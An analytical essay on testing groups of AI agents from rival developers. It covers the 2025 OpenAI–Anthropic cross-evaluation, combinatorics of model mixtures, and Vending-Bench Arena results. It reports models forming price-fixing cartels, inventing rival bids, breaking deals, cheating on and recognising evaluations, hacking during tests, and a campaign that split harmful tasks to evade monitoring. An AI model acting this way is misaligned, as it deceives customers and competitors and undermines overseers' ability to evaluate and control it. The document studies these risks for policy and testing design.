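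A halt works on any mixture of programs because it responds to the price, but it takes effect only after something has gone wrong. The European Union's MiFID II rules, which have applied since January 2018, also require firms to test a trading algorithm before using it, in an environment separate from the live market. The firm must certify to the exchange that it has tested whether the algorithm could contribute to disorderly trading, and explain how it did so. Exchanges must provide test facilities that imitate real trading as closely as possible, including disorderly conditions.

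An exchange can impose such duties because firms need its permission to trade, whereas AI agents from different developers may have no common gatekeeper. Even an exchange's rules do not require rival firms to test their current programs together. The other traders in a test may be simulated, and the simulation could easily omit the behavior that causes trouble in the real market. A simulation that included fast resale would probably have revealed the danger of a sell program that ignored price, but before May 2010 its designers would have needed a reason to include fast resale.

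## Testing one developer's agents against those of its rivals

No exchange or regulator makes rival AI developers test their agents together, but in June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to each run their own safety tests on models the other already sold. They published the results on 27 August, and OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tested in 2025

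Each company accessed the other's models through an API, the interface that lets a customer's software send text to a model and receive its output, so neither needed the other's weights. Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models, which would otherwise have interfered with the tests.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, which tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly by having a version of Claude play a user in long conversations with each model. The researchers judged o3 to be as well behaved as Claude or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily with clearly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event, and every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter users. Claude also scored the conversations, usually without being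 told which model it was scoring, but it might still have given higher scores to text that resembled its own.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both followed an operator's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but they were easier than o3 and o4-mini to trick into producing forbidden content. They declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy without web access. OpenAI also used 13 scenarios that tempted an agent to lie or cheat, such as an impossible programming task. Sonnet 4 and o3 misbehaved least in these scenarios.

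One of OpenAI's results suggests how a mixed group might behave. Models had to act as a maths tutor that never gives away full solutions, while users tried to talk them into it. Sonnet 4 tended to resist appeals to authority, such as a message about a "program director", but often gave in when a user claimed that the rules had changed. o3 showed the opposite pattern. A false message in a mixed group might therefore deceive one developer's agents but not the other's. If the agents that aren't deceived can warn the rest, the mixed group is safer than a group of copies. But if one deceived agent can do the damage alone, the mixed group is vulnerable to both tricks.

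Some of the tests could easily miss a weakness that only the other company's models had. OpenAI's testers found the prompts for a separate test of conflicting instructions by attacking particular models, then replayed them on the rest. Anthropic likewise built some of its scenarios around Claude's known problems.

### Examining each other's models one at a time

Claude and OpenAI's models exchanged many messages in this exercise, but only as examiner and subject. The two companies' published tests examined one model at a time, and none had a Claude agent and an OpenAI agent work on the same code or compete in the same market. Comparing the results could reveal a weakness that both developers' models share, which is a possible common cause of failure, but not how errors spread between their agents or what happens when the agents react to one another.

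Later research has covered more developers in the same way. Anthropic describes a study that compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on over 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between competing principles. The models responded very differently to many of the scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models sabotaged code and assisted fraud in experiments. Neither study was an exchange between companies, although one co-author of the second works at the UK's AISI. No exchange like the one in 2025 seems to have taken place since.

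The two companies drew somewhat different lessons about repeating the exercise. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run and wanted a standard scaffold to make them easier. Bowman and colleagues expected such closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require experience with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing tests for anyone to use would scale better. Published tests are enough to examine a single model, but testing interaction also requires the other company's agents.

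### What keeps developers from testing together

A developer usually cannot test a rival's model before its release. Anthropic did not have access to GPT-5 during the 2025 exercise, and OpenAI launched it before the results came out. Some models never become available. OpenAI did not plan to sell the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so no rival could have learned how its own agents would react to that model.

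A developer needs its rival's consent to access the rival's released models. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that on 1 August 2025, between the joint tests and their publication, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude's API. Anthropic's terms prohibit customers from using Claude to develop competing products, and the company accused OpenAI's engineers of using its coding tools ahead of GPT-5's launch. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had systematically compared Claude with its own models on coding, writing and responses to requests involving self-harm and other dangerous subjects.

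Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but did not clarify whether OpenAI would qualify. The exception is hard to apply because the same comparison can serve both safety evaluation and product development. If OpenAI learns that Claude handles a conversation about self-harm better than GPT does, it has a safety result and a reason to improve its product. OpenAI had not restricted Anthropic's access in return.

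A developer can also change a model without the testers noticing. Lee requested four developers' models by their API names. Three of the names include a version number, but "deepseek-flash" does not, so the same request could reach a different model next year. Lee also used each provider's default setting for output randomness, which the provider could change without renaming the model.

The scaffold used in a test may also differ from those in real use. Bowman and colleagues ran OpenAI's models in a simple scaffold built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in about 6% of the conversations, often by announcing that they would use a tool and then ending their turn without using it. Bowman and colleagues attributed these mistakes to the unfamiliar scaffold. Operators write their own scaffolds and rarely publish them, so a mixed test may show failures caused by the tester's scaffold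 and miss failures caused by an operator's.

The models' APIs don't offer the same controls either. Lee wanted all four models to reason as little as possible and could turn reasoning off in Claude and DeepSeek, but the lowest setting for Gemini and GPT was "minimal". OpenAI's own models accept a "developer message" in addition to the system message. Claude did not, so OpenAI left the developer message out of the main comparison. GPT-4.1 obeyed its instructions much more often when the developer message was included. A test that gives every model the same controls can therefore leave out a protection that real operators use.

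Hidden reasoning makes it harder to explain what a mixed group does. Anthropic could not run tests that require a model's private reasoning on OpenAI's models, because it had no access to that reasoning. In the Hugging Face investigation, the agents' reasoning showed which of them had copied the idea of a mailbox and which had come up with it independently. Outsiders who see only messages and actions may be unable to tell whether a behavior spread from one agent to another or had a common cause.

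Activity logs have the same limitation when several companies each hold only part of them. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and hand them to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the tasks as harmful, although they all ran on its models. If the hackers had divided the tasks among three developers' models, each developer would have had only part of the record.

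Companies may also want to keep a bad result private, as when OpenAI withheld the number of agents it had launched before the Hugging Face attack. In the 2025 exercise, the companies involved showed each other their findings before publication to avoid misunderstandings. Companies can agree to this more easily for a model already on sale than for one whose launch could suffer.

It is less clear how much of an obstacle competition law presents. Companies that jointly tested unreleased models would learn what their rivals were about to sell. The RealPage case shows that American authorities object when competitors pool private data to set prices, but sharing safety results is quite different. An agreement to delay a product after a bad joint result would come closer to what antitrust law restricts. A neutral tester could reduce the problem by telling each company only about its own model and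 letting it decide alone what to do.

### Tests that reach real systems

Realistic tests can do real harm, and that harm is harder to prevent when several organisations share responsibility for a test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI's models and the security company Irregular that closely resembled one Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A source told Axios that the test environments had internet access so that evaluators could assess the models' abilities realistically. But the companies and the testers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and they had different expectations of how the tests would run.

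Those misunderstandings arose between one developer and one tester. A test of agents from three developers would involve at least four parties, and each might assume that another was watching the network. The tester should therefore have sole control of the environment and the authority to stop every agent in it. Simulated websites and customers would be safer than real ones, though less realistic.

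The models may also recognise that they are being tested. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, says that models increasingly cheat in evaluations and learn to recognise them. This problem is worse in a mixed group. If each of ten agents independently has a 10% chance of recognising the test, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one does. That agent could then tell the others, and the test would measure how the group behaves when it knows it is being tested.

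### Ninety-two million mixtures

Even with full access, nobody could test every mixture. With just one developer's four models, a group of ten agents has 286 possible mixtures (13 choose 3), counting only how many agents run on each model.

If six developers offer four models each, there are 24 models and 23 dividers, so the row has 33 places. The number of possible groups is then

33! / (10! × 23!) = 92,561,040

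All but 1,716 (6 × 286) of these combinations mix models from at least two developers. At the pace of Lee's pricing experiment, running every combination once would take nearly 290 years. If it also matters which model gets which role, the number rises to 24¹⁰, or about 63 trillion.

Fortunately, a tester need not run them all to find a problem that many of them have. If a share f of the mixtures goes wrong every time, the chance that n randomly chosen mixtures include at least one of them is

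1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The size of n needed depends on f and hardly at all on the total number of mixtures. Suppose a group goes wrong whenever certain models are present together, whatever the other agents run on:

| Models that must be present | Share of all mixtures | Random mixtures needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| One particular model | 30.3% | 9 |
| Two particular models | 8.5% | 34 |
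| Three particular models | 2.2% | 135 |
| Four particular models | 0.5% | 583 |

Some problems depend on very few participants. In Lee's markets, the presence of GPT sellers was enough to stop most runs from settling. Testing a few dozen random mixtures would very likely expose a problem like that. A tester would have to run about 88 million random mixtures to have the same 95% chance of finding a problem that occurred only in one exact mixture, but such a problem would also rarely arise in practice.

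The table's figures apply when the problem occurs in every run and the tester recognises it. If it occurs in one run out of ten, the tester needs about ten times as many runs. To estimate how often real groups fail, a tester should also choose mixtures in proportion to how common they are, which requires data on who uses which models. After 300 runs chosen this way without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs go wrong, but a rate just below 1% could still mean many failures across millions of groups.

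Worst-case search is a better way to find rare failures. The tester starts with some mixture of models, replaces one agent with another model, keeps the change if the group behaves worse, and repeats. A group of ten has at most 230 possible replacements at each step (ten agents, each with 23 alternatives). The tester can vary prompts and roles in the same way. The search works if the group's behavior worsens gradually as agents are replaced, but it can miss a failure that needs four particular models and shows no sign with only three of them. It also doesn't show how common the failures are.

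A tester could also reduce the number of models by grouping those that behave alike. If the 24 models fell into five types, such as sellers that hold a high price and sellers that follow, ten agents could form only 1,001 mixtures. Grouping models by developer would be a mistake, however, because in the study of 300,000 scenarios even models from the same company often responded very differently. The tester would also have to work out the types again for each kind of task.

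Model updates soon make this testing incomplete. Each of the 24 models appears in about 30% of the mixtures, and the results for those mixtures go out of date when a developer replaces that model.

### Whether anyone can simulate a mixed group

A developer can simulate a mixed group, so the claim that none can is not literally true. Lee put selling agents from four developers in one market, and Emergence AI put four developers' models in one town. Neither had trained any of the models or needed special permission to combine them. A developer has more money and staff than a lone academic, but it may have less freedom, because terms that prohibit building a competing product are a greater problem for OpenAI than for an economist.

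The claim is more convincing for unreleased models, for operators' private scaffolds and for groups of realistic size. About 1,200 agents joined the message board in OpenAI's evaluation, while the mixed experiments described so far had no more than about two dozen. Anthropic's bug hunts and games show that a larger group of copies can behave differently from a small group of the same copies, and there is little reason to expect mixed groups to be simpler.

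Long simulations are expensive too. According to a slide from a talk by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, one run of its business simulation takes 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other tests listed (AI Engineer, 2026). A tester with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between many short tests of different mixtures of agents and a few long ones, but some problems appear only after the agents have interacted for a while.

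A developer does not always need its rivals' unreleased models, though, because it can test its own unreleased model with the ones they already sell and find out before launch how it behaves toward them. This was apparently possible with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs published results for the model, including a contest against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic issued the model's system card.

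### Price cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

That contest was Vending-Bench Arena. It is based on Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the agent manages stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers that may be hostile, and copes with disruptions. In Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and compete for customers. According to *Andon Labs*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the prompt included a threat to shut down agents that earned too little.

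Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic dropped the training that it blamed for such behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation writes that the behaviour then disappeared, but Andon Labs, which ran the test, reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that the model still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did. The change in deception was clearer, as Andon Labs found no examples of it.

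The repair also had drawbacks. Opus 4.8 earned less in the simulation than its predecessors. A commentary, *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, notes that it became worse at resisting prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent reads) and at handling adversarial situations, probably because Anthropic had removed training on them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also describes the model as a less robust agent than Opus 4.7. Anthropic says additional safeguards can close the gap, but the commentary expresses doubt that they do, and an operator might not install them.

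This trade-off matters especially in mixed groups, because a developer can train its own model to be honest and fair but not its rivals' agents, some of which may exploit a model that is easy to deceive. Training a model to resist exploitation can make it more aggressive. The Foundation adds that such training might also make agents hold more firmly to their current goals, which would make them harder for people to correct.

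The improvement did not carry over to the next model. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ by that much about one time in ten. But Fable 5 was also the only one of the three competitors in the Arena to initiate price collusion. Andon Labs suggests this could be because Fable 5 dealt with the other agents much more in general.

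In a later contest, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The agents could email one another under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented bids from rival suppliers, broke truces and ignored requests for refunds, but cautions that the model might not behave this way in a live business.

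Anthropic could have found much of this by testing copies of Claude alone, since copies can form cartels too. But those tests would not have shown how Claude responds when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol offers a deal and then breaks it. A Claude model that never proposed a cartel could still join one proposed by another developer's model, so Anthropic would have to test how Claude responds to such offers. It could use GPT-5.6 Sol itself or a scripted seller that makes the same offer.

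The Arena results therefore support a limited version of the claim that a developer can fix its own copies. Anthropic identified a likely cause in its training, and the next model, Opus 4.8, behaved better. But Opus 4.8 presumably differed from its predecessors in other ways too. To confirm the cause, Anthropic would have to train two versions of one model that differed only in the suspect training and run both in the same contests.

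### Who could run fuller tests

In their report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues conclude that some failures between organisations' agents are beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls, and that voluntary coalitions can't close every gap either. The controls they propose depend on things that are still missing, including multi-agent evaluation and standards for identifying agents. Testers also need a way to identify agents, because they can't choose a realistic mix of models without knowing which ones are active in a market. The report describes these gaps for policymakers but doesn't recommend who should fill them.

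Government institutes are well placed to run such tests. AISI already tests several developers' models, and it ran seven models in the evaluation in which agents acted against real people and organisations. It could put models from different developers in one environment without any developer seeing a rival's model. In its account of the 2025 exercise, OpenAI also thought that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, could help with common scaffolding. But AISI's incident shows that an institute can lose control of a test too, and an institute would still need operators to supply their scaffolds. Joint tests would also add to the work of evaluators, who already struggle to keep up, as the title of Axios' article suggests.

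A shared test venue could run such tests more regularly. Stock exchanges have to provide test facilities for trading firms, and a marketplace for AI agents could do something similar. Developers would supply fixed versions of their models through an API, without handing over the weights, and operators would submit the agents they intend to use. The venue would hold the complete logs and give each participant only those that concern its own agent. Before admitting a new agent, the venue could run it with a random selection of those already trading. This is most feasible under what Reid and colleagues call federated governance, where participants accept common rules, whereas an operator on the open internet could decline to take part.

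The outside evaluators that developers promised to admit in September 2026 would have a different kind of access, since they could examine unreleased models, private reasoning and records of earlier incidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. The six days that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent at OpenAI show how much such access can reveal about one developer's agents.

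But each team would work inside only one company at a time. An evaluator at Anthropic could test an unreleased Claude with the GPT models already on sale, but not with the one OpenAI was about to release. If one organisation had evaluators in both companies, it could run the same tests in each and compare the results, provided both companies let it share them internally. It might learn, for instance, that one model often proposes cartels and the other readily accepts them, which would be a strong reason to test the two together.

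To test their agents against each other, the companies could connect two closed environments through a narrow channel that carries only text, with each model staying on its developer's computers. The evaluators would read everything that passed through and be able to cut the connection. They would have to build the channel very carefully, because OpenAI's agents organised an attack through a server that was only supposed to deliver software packages.
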